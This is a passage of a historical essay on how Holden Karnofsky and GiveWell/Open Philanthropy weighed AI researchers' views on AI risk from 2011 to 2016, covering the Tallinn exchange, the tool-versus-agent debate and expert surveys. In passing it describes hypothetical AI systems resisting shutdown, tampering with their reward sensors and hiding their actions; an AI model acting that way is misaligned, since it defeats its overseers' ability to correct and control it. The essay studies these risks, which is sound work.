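During the interview the staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found none, and now gave them money. Karnofsky had not known this, and said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

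Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and then exchanged emails until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and the emails. Tallinn had talked to AI developers and reported that they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He later added that developers of narrow AI were usually unaware of them, and that those who did know had often learned of them through the institute's work. On this reading, the experts had no unstated counterarguments because they had not yet heard the argument.

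Tallinn's method suited the question better than Karnofsky's because he asked experts for their reasons instead of inferring them, but it was very informal. The institute's account of the Bay Area trip omits whom he spoke to and how many, and the institute benefited from the trip. A developer questioned between meetings may also miss an objection that would occur to them a week later. Tallinn's conversations are fair evidence that no rebuttal was well known among developers, but they could not show that a good one was impossible.

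Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed little about when human-level AI might arrive. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance that it would happen within two decades, and Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable. They disagreed about whether anyone could usefully prepare. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", which made him feel like a patient with a terminal disease who will try anything. Karnofsky thought the institute's work resembled designing Facebook before the internet existed. He expected people to build many powerful narrow programs first. One that was very good at philosophy, for example, might quickly redo all of the institute's work.

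Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that the steps people associate with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but said that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might be on its way. A donor can accept Karnofsky's argument and still believe the danger is real, because it implies only that money spent early is probably wasted.

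Karnofsky told Tallinn that he would change his mind if an argument persuaded him on its merits or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". The Less Wrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes his conclusion that their disagreement had more to do with philosophy and social science than with computer science. They differed, for example, over how to act on low probabilities and how people would use a powerful AI.

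That conclusion weakened the case for deferring to AI researchers, because someone who builds vision systems has no special authority on how to act on low probabilities. But when Karnofsky wrote his critique a year later, he still expected the missing counterargument to come from computer scientists.

### Tools and agents

By then he thought he had probably found it. For years he had wondered why the institute assumed that advanced AI would act by itself, but he had not considered the point important because he left the judgement to experts. In 2011 he began to press people on it. None of the institute's supporters gave him a answer that convinced him, and friends in technical fields often found his alternative intuitive.

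In May 2012, Karnofsky based his second and best-known objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the distinction between tools and agents. He called a program like Google Maps a tool. It considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, replace with another or ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

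Both start by finding the action with the best predicted result:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big)$$

Here *D* is a fixed body of data, *f* predicts what will happen if someone takes action *a*, and *U* scores that outcome. An agent carries out *a\**. A tool only shows the user *a\**, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it carries out whichever action scores best. A tool running the same calculation would only report that staying switched on leads to more chess.

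Karnofsky argued that people should expect advanced AI to be a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one. Even Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning program, could display its candidate answers with a score for each. He complained that Omohundro had assumed the opposite by defining an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. He added that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, and would make earlier theory on the subject pointless. He thought the institute was, if anything, increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

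The distinction could also explain the experts' silence. People who spend their careers building tools might see no need to refute a theory about agents. But Karnofsky had little evidence that this was their reason. His friends liked the idea when he suggested it, but that showed only that it was plausible. The only AI researcher he named as picturing something similar was Shane Legg, who had ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

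### How Tallinn and the institute replied

The simplest of Tallinn's objections in his exchange with Karnofsky was that a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent. The code asks the tool for the best action, carries it out and repeats. In Tallinn's example, it keeps asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion would probably be easy but thought that sensible people would not attempt it. He thought a greedy person would rather ask the tool for superweapons, and would have no use for the institute's theories anyway.

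He accepted that a powerful tool would be "enormously dangerous", since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. If he was right about tools, people faced less risk of losing control of a machine and more risk that someone would use one to seize power. Donors would still have had a problem to work on, but a different one from the institute's.

Tallinn also worried about the prediction function *f*. He wanted to know what would stop a powerful system from taking far more computing power if it needed that to answer an extremely hard question. Karnofsky saw *f* as an ordinary calculation on data it had already received, with no means of interfering with anything.

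Finally, Tallinn argued that the institute's work would be worthless only if three conditions all held: the first human-level AI was a tool, it had no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AI. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all three would hold with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, leaving a 27% chance that the work would matter. Tallinn himself put the probability of the whole scenario below 10%. Karnofsky answered that narrow AI would most likely make the work obsolete before any of this became relevant.

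Yudkowsky published his own reply in June 2012. He pointed out that no program can check every possible action, so a real planner has to take shortcuts, and its advice will depend on them as well as on how it scores actions. Explaining the advice is also hard. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify the claim. If its designers tell it to prefer plans that people understand, it has to predict and influence what its users believe, which brings back the problem of specifying a goal.

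Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Asking a person takes time and costs money, so engineers remove that step whenever they trust the machine enough. Karnofsky had expected engineers to be cautious about this trust. He and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about how people behave under commercial pressure, as Karnofsky had noticed with Tallinn.

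Yudkowsky also listed people who had thought about the future of AI, including McCarthy, Minsky, Good and Norvig, and observed that none of them had proposed tools, meaning software that only gives advice, as the obvious solution. Other critics had each told him that a different solution was obvious. If the distinction between tools and agents had been the field's unspoken reason for ignoring the institute, some of the researchers who did speak should have mentioned it. Hawkins came nearest when he said that machines would have no ambitions unless people built them in, but he was talking about motives rather than tools.

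Yudkowsky argued in reply that building a safe tool would take the same specialist skills as building a safe agent. That is a reason to train such specialists, but it left unanswered whether the institute was the right place to train them, which a donor also needed to know. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique and conceded that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

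### Reasons that did not depend on the experts

Two of Karnofsky's three main objections did not concern tools. He thought that even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked a proof that an AI was safe, switching it on would end badly more than 90% of the time. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have often proved a scheme secure and later discovered an error in the proof or in the definition of "secure". Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the figure.

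He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant. Together the two estimates leave less than a 1% chance that the institute's theory would both matter and work. A chance that small need not rule out a donation when human survival is at stake, and in 2010 he had written that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment. His argument therefore relied heavily on his fear that the institute would make things worse.

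Karnofsky listed the possibility that human-level AI was too far off to matter among his lesser objections. He also wondered whether a powerful AI would attack people or negotiate with them, since people want mosquitoes gone and are far more intelligent, yet have not exterminated them. He wrote that he would have considered the institute's case strong if these had been his only objections. AI researchers' best-supported doubts were about timing, so those doubts alone would not have kept him from finding the case strong.

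He had severe complaints about the organisation: it had published little for its size, had few achievements to support its claim of unusual insight into rational thinking, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Its best-known supporters were Thiel and Kurzweil, and as far as he could tell, neither agreed with its specific views.

Muehlhauser largely confirmed the complaints about management. In the comments below the critique, he wrote that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan and at best a broken donor database, and that many of the remedies came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. These problems alone gave donors good reason to wait, regardless of what AI researchers thought.

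Many supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this argument, calling it "Pascal's Mugging", a term from the institute itself.

In August 2010 Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, used voting to suggest that a tiny chance of success can justify acting. A single vote in some American swing states has roughly a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a case of Pascal's mugging. A donation with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce that risk by an average of one in a billion, which is worth about seven lives when 7 billion people are alive.

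Karnofsky answered that he did not object to low probabilities as such. If he trusted the numbers, he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one expected death. He refused to pay when he had no idea of the probability and the only argument for giving was the size of the stakes. Beckstead replied that a person who cannot estimate a probability exactly may still be sure it exceeds some minimum, but Karnofsky was not comfortable setting any minimum for the institute's chance of success.

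The institute's staff agreed with Karnofsky that such arguments were invalid and said they did not rely on them. Tallinn did not rely on them either, because he thought a disaster quite likely. This reason also depended partly on the experts. An outsider who cannot judge an argument usually relies on experts for a minimum probability, so the lack of endorsements may partly explain why Karnofsky could not set one.

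Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money from the institute and suggested a fund they could reserve for future work on risks to human survival. He called reducing such risks a fairly promising area and promised to investigate it. His deference to experts probably did more to delay that investigation than to decide his verdict on the institute, since his other criticisms were enough to support it. He said in 2016 that this deference had kept him from taking his own disagreement seriously until about mid-2011, and until then he had tested neither the institute's argument nor his answer to it.

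Other donors reached similar conclusions without relying on the opinions of AI researchers. In the Less Wrong discussion *Transparency and Accountability*, one contributor preferred GiveWell's top charities, VillageReach and Stop TB, to the institute even for donors who care above all about the far future. Another participant, who did not rely on those opinions either, objected that a tuberculosis charity can count the cases it prevents but basic research cannot show such results while it is under way. This participant wrote that nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in cities destroyed per year before it was finished.

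### The panel GiveWell did not cite

GiveWell did not cite the AAAI panel in the 2010 blog post, the interview with the institute, the exchange with Tallinn or the 2012 critique. Karnofsky does not mention it in his 2016 account of how his views on AI changed. He gave weight to the lack of endorsements, and there is no sign that the panel's scepticism influenced him. GiveWell (2014) interviewed the panel member Tom Mitchell in February 2014, and *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) records a conversation with another member.

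The interim report would have given Karnofsky stronger evidence than silence, since it at least stated a view. But it would not have supplied the hidden argument, because it contained nothing like the distinction between tools and agents, or any other separate reason for doubting loss of control. He could have read it as confirmation that experts disagreed with the institute, or as a sign that even experts who had met to discuss the subject had no rebuttal ready.

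He did not use the available polls in his critique either, although he thanked Alexander Kruel, who had recently questioned dozens of academics about AI risk, for commenting on a draft. GiveWell's first notes to mention such polls are *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, points to the 2008 Oxford survey and the survey by Müller and Bostrom, but warns that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to write about it. He also cites the judge Richard Posner, who thought that a danger so severe but so distant justified only research for the time being.

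Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who both gave to prevent global catastrophes and put heavy weight on future generations. Many people in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, did care about the far future. He suggested that they held back partly because they lacked a recommendation they trusted, and that many would probably be interested in contributing if GiveWell made one. GiveWell's caution may therefore have affected many donors besides its own staff.

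### October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, whose institute was now called MIRI. According to the transcript (MIRI 2014), Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three of them kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was. He no longer asked who endorsed MIRI and instead wanted to know whether it should build a safe AI itself or publish results for everyone, whether its technical work would prove useful, and whether it was attracting the right people.

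Steinhardt and Amodei raised the kind of specific objection that Karnofsky had long supposed experts had. They doubted that anyone would build Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, because a program clever enough to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy. Steinhardt called the machine "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between happiness and a smile, but that its programmers would have misread its goal from its past behaviour.

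Karnofsky still believed that people would solve many of the hardest problems later, with the help of advanced tools. But he now had another explanation for why academics did not work on them. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting, he says that academics mainly lack "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a subject by how much good the work would do. He expected many of them to work on the problem well if someone could get them to do it. Academics who choose their subjects for other reasons may ignore a serious danger without having an argument against it. In January 2014 GiveWell began a shallow investigation of AI risk and started asking researchers for their reasons.

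## What AI researchers told GiveWell in 2014, and what followed

As part of its shallow investigation, GiveWell published notes on conversations with Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. Mitchell and Dietterich had sat on the AAAI panel. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, interviewed all three, and Steinhardt joined him for the first two. The notes are GiveWell's summaries, not transcripts, but they attribute reasons to named researchers, which Horvitz and Selman did not do in the panel's interim report.

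### Tom Mitchell: not for 20 to 40 years

Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, mostly wanted to talk about other problems. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he complained that muddled thinking about privacy stops people from putting data to good use. Phones, for example, could identify everyone who had recently spent time near a patient with a very contagious disease. He also shared the panel's worry about smartphone viruses.

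He ranked the risk from very advanced AI below both problems and thought it was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He added that researchers have few incentives to build a machine that might threaten society, while criminals have clear incentives to write viruses.

His point about incentives is a good reason to doubt that anyone would build a dangerous machine on purpose, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, whose owner only wanted good chess. Mitchell himself could imagine an accident in the very long run. He and his colleagues could still mostly understand his Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that learned language without acting on the world. But a more sophisticated successor might send emails, and if it somehow acquired a motive to hide its actions, it might cause unanticipated harm. He thought researchers should spend at least a little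 time on such questions.

Mitchell's main objection was therefore about timing, and 20 to 40 years is not very long for a philanthropist. According to Coefficient Giving, when Karnofsky argued in 2016 for making AI a priority, he called a 20-year window "urgent" because philanthropy often takes that long to build up a field.

### Tom Dietterich: memory limits and jet engines

Dietterich told GiveWell that he saw no evidence that an intelligence explosion was likely, though he did not rule one out. His technical reason for doubt was that learning programs run out of memory. In the 2000s he had worked on CALO, a DARPA-funded digital assistant, some of whose developers later built Apple's Siri. CALO could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

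Part of this objection depends on the price of disks. If the same budget buys twice as much storage every two years, then after 20 years it buys 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much, and a program that once filled its disks in a week can run for almost 20 years. Dietterich's point about forgetting was stronger. A program can accumulate more memories than it can handle, however many disks it has, and hardly anyone was studying how to prevent this. Forgetting was therefore an unsolved problem in 2014, though nobody had shown that it was unsolvable. The objection also applies only to runaway improvement, and people could lose control of a machine that never improves itself.

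He also saw little economic incentive to build human-level AI, because there is less to gain from automating tasks that people already do well. This argument is less convincing, since employers pay wages for those tasks.

Dietterich also questioned whether he was the right person to ask. He said AI researchers may not be especially suited to questions of AI safety, just as the developers of jet propulsion may not have been well placed to judge whether people would use it to break speed records or to build bombers. He wanted lawyers, philosophers and economists to join in. He said the AAAI panel had been interesting but "did not produce many concrete results", and he thought the issues needed much more investigation. He expected research grants to attract academics to safety, which interested funding agencies less than making AI more capable.

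### Stuart Russell: a weaker case for delay

Russell told GiveWell on 28 February that the case for putting off work on the risks was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier. He said that progress had sped up in many areas of AI and that a company could earn billions from a slightly better algorithm. He expected a race to improve and deploy powerful systems once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, and thought regulators might struggle to keep up. His wording allows that delay may have been more reasonable when the panel met in 2009.

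Russell and Mitchell disagreed less about incentives than they seemed to. Mitchell meant incentives to build something dangerous, while Russell meant incentives to build something capable. Mitchell's point is the important one if capable systems are safe unless somebody makes them dangerous. Russell did not believe they were, because he could not see how to give a machine acceptable goals. Nobody knew how to write the goals down. A programmer could instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward. But somebody would still have to define when the program earns the reward, and that definition could be wrong in the same way.

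He also distinguished machines that make decisions from machines that only check whether statements are true, which he called theorem-provers. He considered theorem-provers less dangerous because they can do harm mostly through people who act on their answers, and he thought the main question would be who was allowed to own one. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, but Russell did not conclude that people could stop worrying about agents.

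He suggested that about a dozen researchers go away together for a week or two to work out a technical framework. He thought publishing it and getting some useful results would take a few years, after which government funders might take over.

None of the three argued that a highly capable machine would be safe. Mitchell and Dietterich doubted that one would arrive soon or improve without limit, but both still wanted more thought about the risks. Three interviews can't represent a field, and these opinions weren't independent. Mitchell suggested that GiveWell talk to Horvitz, Manuela Veloso and Dietterich next, all of whom had been on the AAAI panel. An evaluator who follows such recommendations can keep interviewing people from the same small group.

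### The June 2014 ranking

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, June 2014) compared the dangers that GiveWell had looked into. Berger counted a risk as a global catastrophic risk if it could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. Such risks did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability, because catastrophes are so rare that a donor can hardly tell whether a grant has made one less likely.

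Berger first set aside most natural dangers. Suppose humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years. The chance of surviving 300,000 years, or 30 such periods, would be

$$0.9^{30}\approx 4\%$$

Since people have survived about that long, the natural risk is probably lower. Estimates for particular dangers were consistent with this. For example, the chance of an untracked asteroid possibly causing a global catastrophe over the next century was estimated at about 1 in 100,000. New technologies have no such record, so the argument doesn't show that their risk is low.

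His three leading candidates, in order, were biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons), geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and AI. He thought each might carry a risk of 1% or more of extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, but stressed that such risks are very hard to quantify. He was not confident that AI belonged ahead of several candidates he had left out, and guessed that AI would get less money than the other two.

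Berger was cautious because most AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was generally inclined "to defer to the preponderance of expert opinion". But he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported this lack of concern. He suggested that a donor could pay for one, and that it would be valuable even if it showed that most researchers were right.

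This was a better use of expert opinion than Karnofsky's in 2012. Karnofsky had assumed that the experts had good reasons and had tried to guess them. Berger treated the reasons, which were still missing five years after Asilomar, as something that funding could supply.

Karnofsky wrote in a note added to the same post that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify work with a fairly low chance of having any effect. GiveWell was trying to find out whether researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing, or despite the possibility that action might help. He guessed the latter.

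### The slides behind "the majority"

Berger supported his statement about the majority of AI researchers with a link to "slides 20-22" of a presentation he did not name. It was almost certainly the AAAI panel's briefing at IJCAI in July 2009, which Horvitz and Selman moderated and whose slides are still available on AAAI's page about the panel. Berger says that researchers saw crime and accidents in crucial systems as worth preparing for, and Horvitz and Selman's interim report describes criminal use of AI as one of the shorter-term dangers. When Nick Beckstead, by then a former GiveWell employee, challenged the statement in the comments on the GiveWell blog, he treated it as a claim about the panel and quoted the panel's phrase about the low likelihood of radical outcomes. Berger defended it on the same basis.

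If so, the panel did influence a charity assessment five years later, as Berger's main evidence of what the field thought. IJCAI (2009) lists Mitchell and Dietterich among the six members who presented the panel's findings, so Berger's slides and his two sceptical interviews came partly from the same people, which made his evidence narrower than it looked. The slides were also out of date. Five years after the panel, Selman reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

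### Does half a percent count as a dismissal?

Beckstead objected that Berger had ignored the survey by Müller and Bostrom, whose results were not yet fully published. According to Beckstead, the median answer among the most-cited authors was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. He multiplied the two:

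$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

That is one chance in 200 of a fast transition followed by catastrophe. Beckstead thought the calculation probably understated the risk that the respondents had in mind. The 10% covers both fast and slow transitions, and a fast one would presumably be more dangerous. Müller and Bostrom later published an average of 8%, and using that instead of the 10% gives a product of 0.4%.

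Berger replied that they disagreed mostly about words. He could believe that most credible researchers would put the chance of such a catastrophe above 0.1%. But he considered the AAAI panel, "for all its issues", a better gauge of expert opinion than a survey that 71% of the people contacted did not answer. He was not convinced by Müller and Bostrom's argument that those people held similar views to the ones who did answer. He also suspected that people are reluctant to give odds as long as 1,000 to 1 even for things they consider very unlikely, so a survey answer of 0.5% might mean little more than "no".

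Beckstead agreed that the panel deserved more weight than the survey, but not all the weight. He suggested that less worried people might have organised the panel, that its report might have left out a sizeable minority, and that its members might have called a 5% chance of a fast transition a "low likelihood". He thought that hearing a figure between 0.1% and 0.5% from AI researchers would make most people more worried about AI.

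He was right about that, and Berger conceded the main point when he said his summary was compatible with probabilities high enough to justify concern. A donor therefore could not infer from "most experts do not see a substantial risk" that the cause was unimportant. Berger's own threshold for a global risk worth considering was about 1% in a century, and his asteroid estimate was 1 in 100,000. The word "substantial" is too vague to guide a donor on risks between those two numbers.

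### The pause and the conference

GiveWell had wanted to hear what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation in Boston concerned with risks to humanity, was planning a conference on the subject for January 2015. The pause was sensible because the conference would bring together many of the people GiveWell would otherwise have had to interview one by one. Steinhardt and Howie Lempel attended on GiveWell's behalf.

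In early 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The open letter that followed made it fairly clear to the staff that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful research on them could begin. The staff now considered AI highly important and worth investing in. They still ranked biosecurity first, partly because it suited a full-time specialist, and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

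Open Philanthropy's remaining doubt was about what opportunities other donors would leave it to fund. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had just promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Karnofsky later recalled worrying that the events that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the cause might stop being neglected just as he came to believe in it.

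### What a signature meant

Open Philanthropy published the results of the shallow investigation in August 2015. By then its staff were less sure how to interpret the open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter linked to a longer document that mentioned loss of control among many other topics, so a person could sign with only self-driving cars in mind. The report, now on Coefficient Giving's website, argues that either reading supports work on the risk. If the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, the problem deserves more attention because experts take it seriously. If they didn't mean that but signed without adding a disclaimer, they had probably not engaged with the question. That would also be a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine a possible catastrophe might be failing to do so.

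An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts deserves suspicion. Whether it holds up depends on what the donor believed before the letter. Let *R* be a serious risk. Let *J* mean that the experts had judged the argument and rejected it, *N* that they had not examined it, and *W* that they had examined it and were worried. Then

$$P(R)=P(R\mid J)P(J)+P(R\mid N)P(N)+P(R\mid W)P(W)$$

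Suppose a donor gives these states probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and puts the chance of a serious risk in them at 2%, 10% and 30% respectively. The donor's overall estimate is 1% + 4% + 3% = 8%. If the letter rules out *J*, the estimate rises to 10% if the signatories had not thought about the matter and to 30% if they were worried. Both exceed 8%, so the argument can work, but only if the letter makes it less likely that the experts had considered the danger and rejected it.

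The names on the letter cast doubt on that. At least seven of the AAAI panel's 25 members are on Coefficient Giving's list of prominent signatories, including both chairs as well as Mitchell and Dietterich. These panel members had discussed an intelligence explosion for months. Less than a year before the letter, Mitchell had told GiveWell that the risk was probably not significant for decades. He could sign without contradicting himself, especially since the linked document quotes the panel's "overall skepticism" alongside its request for more research. Neither reading fits such signatories well, because they had given the question some thought and supported research without being very worried.

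The argument is stronger as a point about neglectedness. A donor who learns that researchers signed without thinking might leave the probability of catastrophe at 8% and still conclude that nobody qualified was checking the risk. That makes the next person to check more useful, whatever they find.

### The search for good objections

Open Philanthropy got better evidence by looking for critics. By August 2015 its staff had approached senior computer scientists, attended the conference and read the replies to Bostrom's book, searching for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They distinguished this claim from the weaker one that the risks might never materialise. They recommended an online discussion at Edge.org as representative of the objections they had found, which they considered largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics were attacking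 the idea of conscious machines with bad feelings, when the problem was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

This was the test Karnofsky had been unable to run in 2012. Experts with strong counterarguments had little reason to publish them before the book, but once the subject was famous they had an audience and some professional incentive. If decisive objections had been common knowledge in the field, some of them should have appeared within a year. But the people judging those objections were not neutral. Open Philanthropy's two technical advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, both thought the risk worth working on, and the report recommends a collection of replies to critics by Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI. Readers could at least check the judgement themselves, because the staff pointed them to what the critics had written.

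The staff also listed reasons for doubt. Narrow AI might change the world so much that the current picture of the risk would become irrelevant, and non-agents might arrive before agents, as Karnofsky had argued. The largest risks were probably at least two decades away, so later researchers might do all the important work. Against this, the staff cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which many respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. A year earlier, Berger had trusted the panel over this survey. The 2015 report uses the survey to support its timeline, while warning that nobody had vetted the answers, and mentions the panel only in a quotation in a footnote.

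### The first grant and the 2016 decision

The first grant followed in 2015, when Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, though Musk remained the main funder. About 300 teams had applied for nearly $100 million in total, ten times what Musk had promised. Dietterich had predicted that grants would attract academics, and the applications showed that many were willing to do the work. They didn't show that the applicants were worried, since researchers apply for money on all sorts of subjects. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose them.

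In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced that AI would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky put at least a 10% chance on "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Berger and Oehlsen later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this forecast "felt very bold at the time". Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because people would try to prevent one, but he thought the chance might be high enough to matter. He committed senior staff time more than money, because few projects were ready to fund.

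His biggest reservation had long been tractability. He used to think that future AI would be so different from present systems that early technical work would probably be useless. By 2016 he gave that argument less weight, because powerful AI might come sooner and because researchers had shown him concrete problems, including one in reinforcement learning. A program that learns to maximise its reward in a video game can only do so by playing better. A more capable program acting in the real world might find that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being switched off so that the reward continues. It might discover this only after its designers had finished testing it. Such problems supplied some of the technical substance that Russell had complained was missing.

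Before the announcement, Open Philanthropy had also asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, seeking out sceptics, and had spoken to 25. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in private laboratories. The staff met only "a couple" of strong sceptics, fewer than they had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. Those who had views were mostly supportive.

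This was the best evidence yet that experts had been silent because they had not engaged, but a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten missing conversations would have been with strong sceptics, and two of the 25 were also strong sceptics, then strong sceptics would make up 12 of 35, or about a third. People also tend to be polite to a foundation that may soon give grants. Because the conversations were confidential, outsiders could not examine the sceptics' reasons, which had also been a problem with the AAAI panel. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber" of close advisers and sympathetic friends. The staff said the conversations had made them only slightly more positive.

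### No locus of expertise

Later in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky explained that he had been wrong to assume that an important subject must have experts and that their silence must be significant. He concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because the risks combine technical and social questions, do not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and do not fall naturally within any branch of computer science. He could think of nobody who clearly qualified as an expert, and nobody who had thought more about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

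Dietterich's remark about jet engines supports this conclusion, and he had no stake in Karnofsky's change of mind. But the conclusion goes a little too far if it suggests that AI researchers had nothing to contribute. They knew more than anyone about what current systems could do and how future ones might fail, and Karnofsky relied on them to judge grant proposals. He had treated their expertise as covering the whole question when it covered only part of it.

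Karnofsky describes the change as gradual. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Bostrom's book then came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, found its message much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. He was very surprised when it was taken seriously and friends told him many of its points were new to their colleagues. Reports from the conference persuaded him that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments was false.

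Some of Karnofsky's reasons had nothing to do with experts. As he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he began to suspect that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how either reached its decisions. Both points weakened his best argument from 2012. MIRI had also become better run, and he had come to think that people could sometimes foresee important things by reasoning alone. His favourite example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued from simple principles for women's rights and the abolition of slavery long before most people accepted either. Bentham is a weak example, because people remember the reasoners who turned out to be right. Karnofsky knew this, but thought it only partly explained the pattern.

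He made three changes to his method:

- He would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is wrong.
- He would give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism take seriously.
- He would spend more time investigating ideas that sound "wacky" but important, and would need less proof before concluding that experts had failed to engage with an idea instead of refuting it.

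Karnofsky kept his rule of not betting on any idea he had not investigated thoroughly. That rule makes the first and third changes fairly safe, since at worst they waste time. The second is riskier because it still accepts a group's opinion in place of an argument, and the new group is smaller, with members who know one another and read the same things. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, for instance, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence.

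### How well the recollection holds up

The self-assessment relies on one person's memory of nine years, and he wrote it after he had committed staff and money to the cause he once doubted. The earlier documents confirm its outline, including the timing of the June 2014 note, the pause and the "major update" of early 2015, but nobody can check what he heard from friends about their colleagues in San Francisco.

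The documents differ from his account on some details. He quotes his June 2014 note accurately but omits the part where he agreed that expert opinion counted against early preparation and relied instead on the size of the stakes. At that point he had decided that the stakes outweighed the experts' doubts, rather than stopped deferring to them.

Karnofsky also lists Russell's agreement that machines might have the wrong values among the reactions to Bostrom's book. The book may have made him notice Russell's view, but Russell had already described the problem in his textbook and explained it to GiveWell in February 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out.

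Karnofsky also says he saw no AI researchers respond to the book with anything like his distinction between tools and agents. That may be true of the public debate, but the idea was more familiar to researchers than he remembered. Russell had compared agents with theorem-provers in his interview, and Dietterich had told GiveWell that most AI researchers build specific tools and that giving factory robots autonomy might be undesirable. Neither offered this as a reason to dismiss the risk, so Karnofsky could fairly conclude that the distinction did not explain the field's silence.

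## How researchers' opinion changed, 2014–2026

AI researchers began to discuss long-term risk openly in 2014 and 2015. More of them came to support research on it between 2016 and 2022, and by late 2023 they expected human-level AI much sooner than they had a year earlier. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have barely moved since 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom surveyed the field's most-cited researchers. Researchers' willingness to discuss the risk in public therefore changed much more than their estimates of it.

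### *Superintelligence* and its first readers

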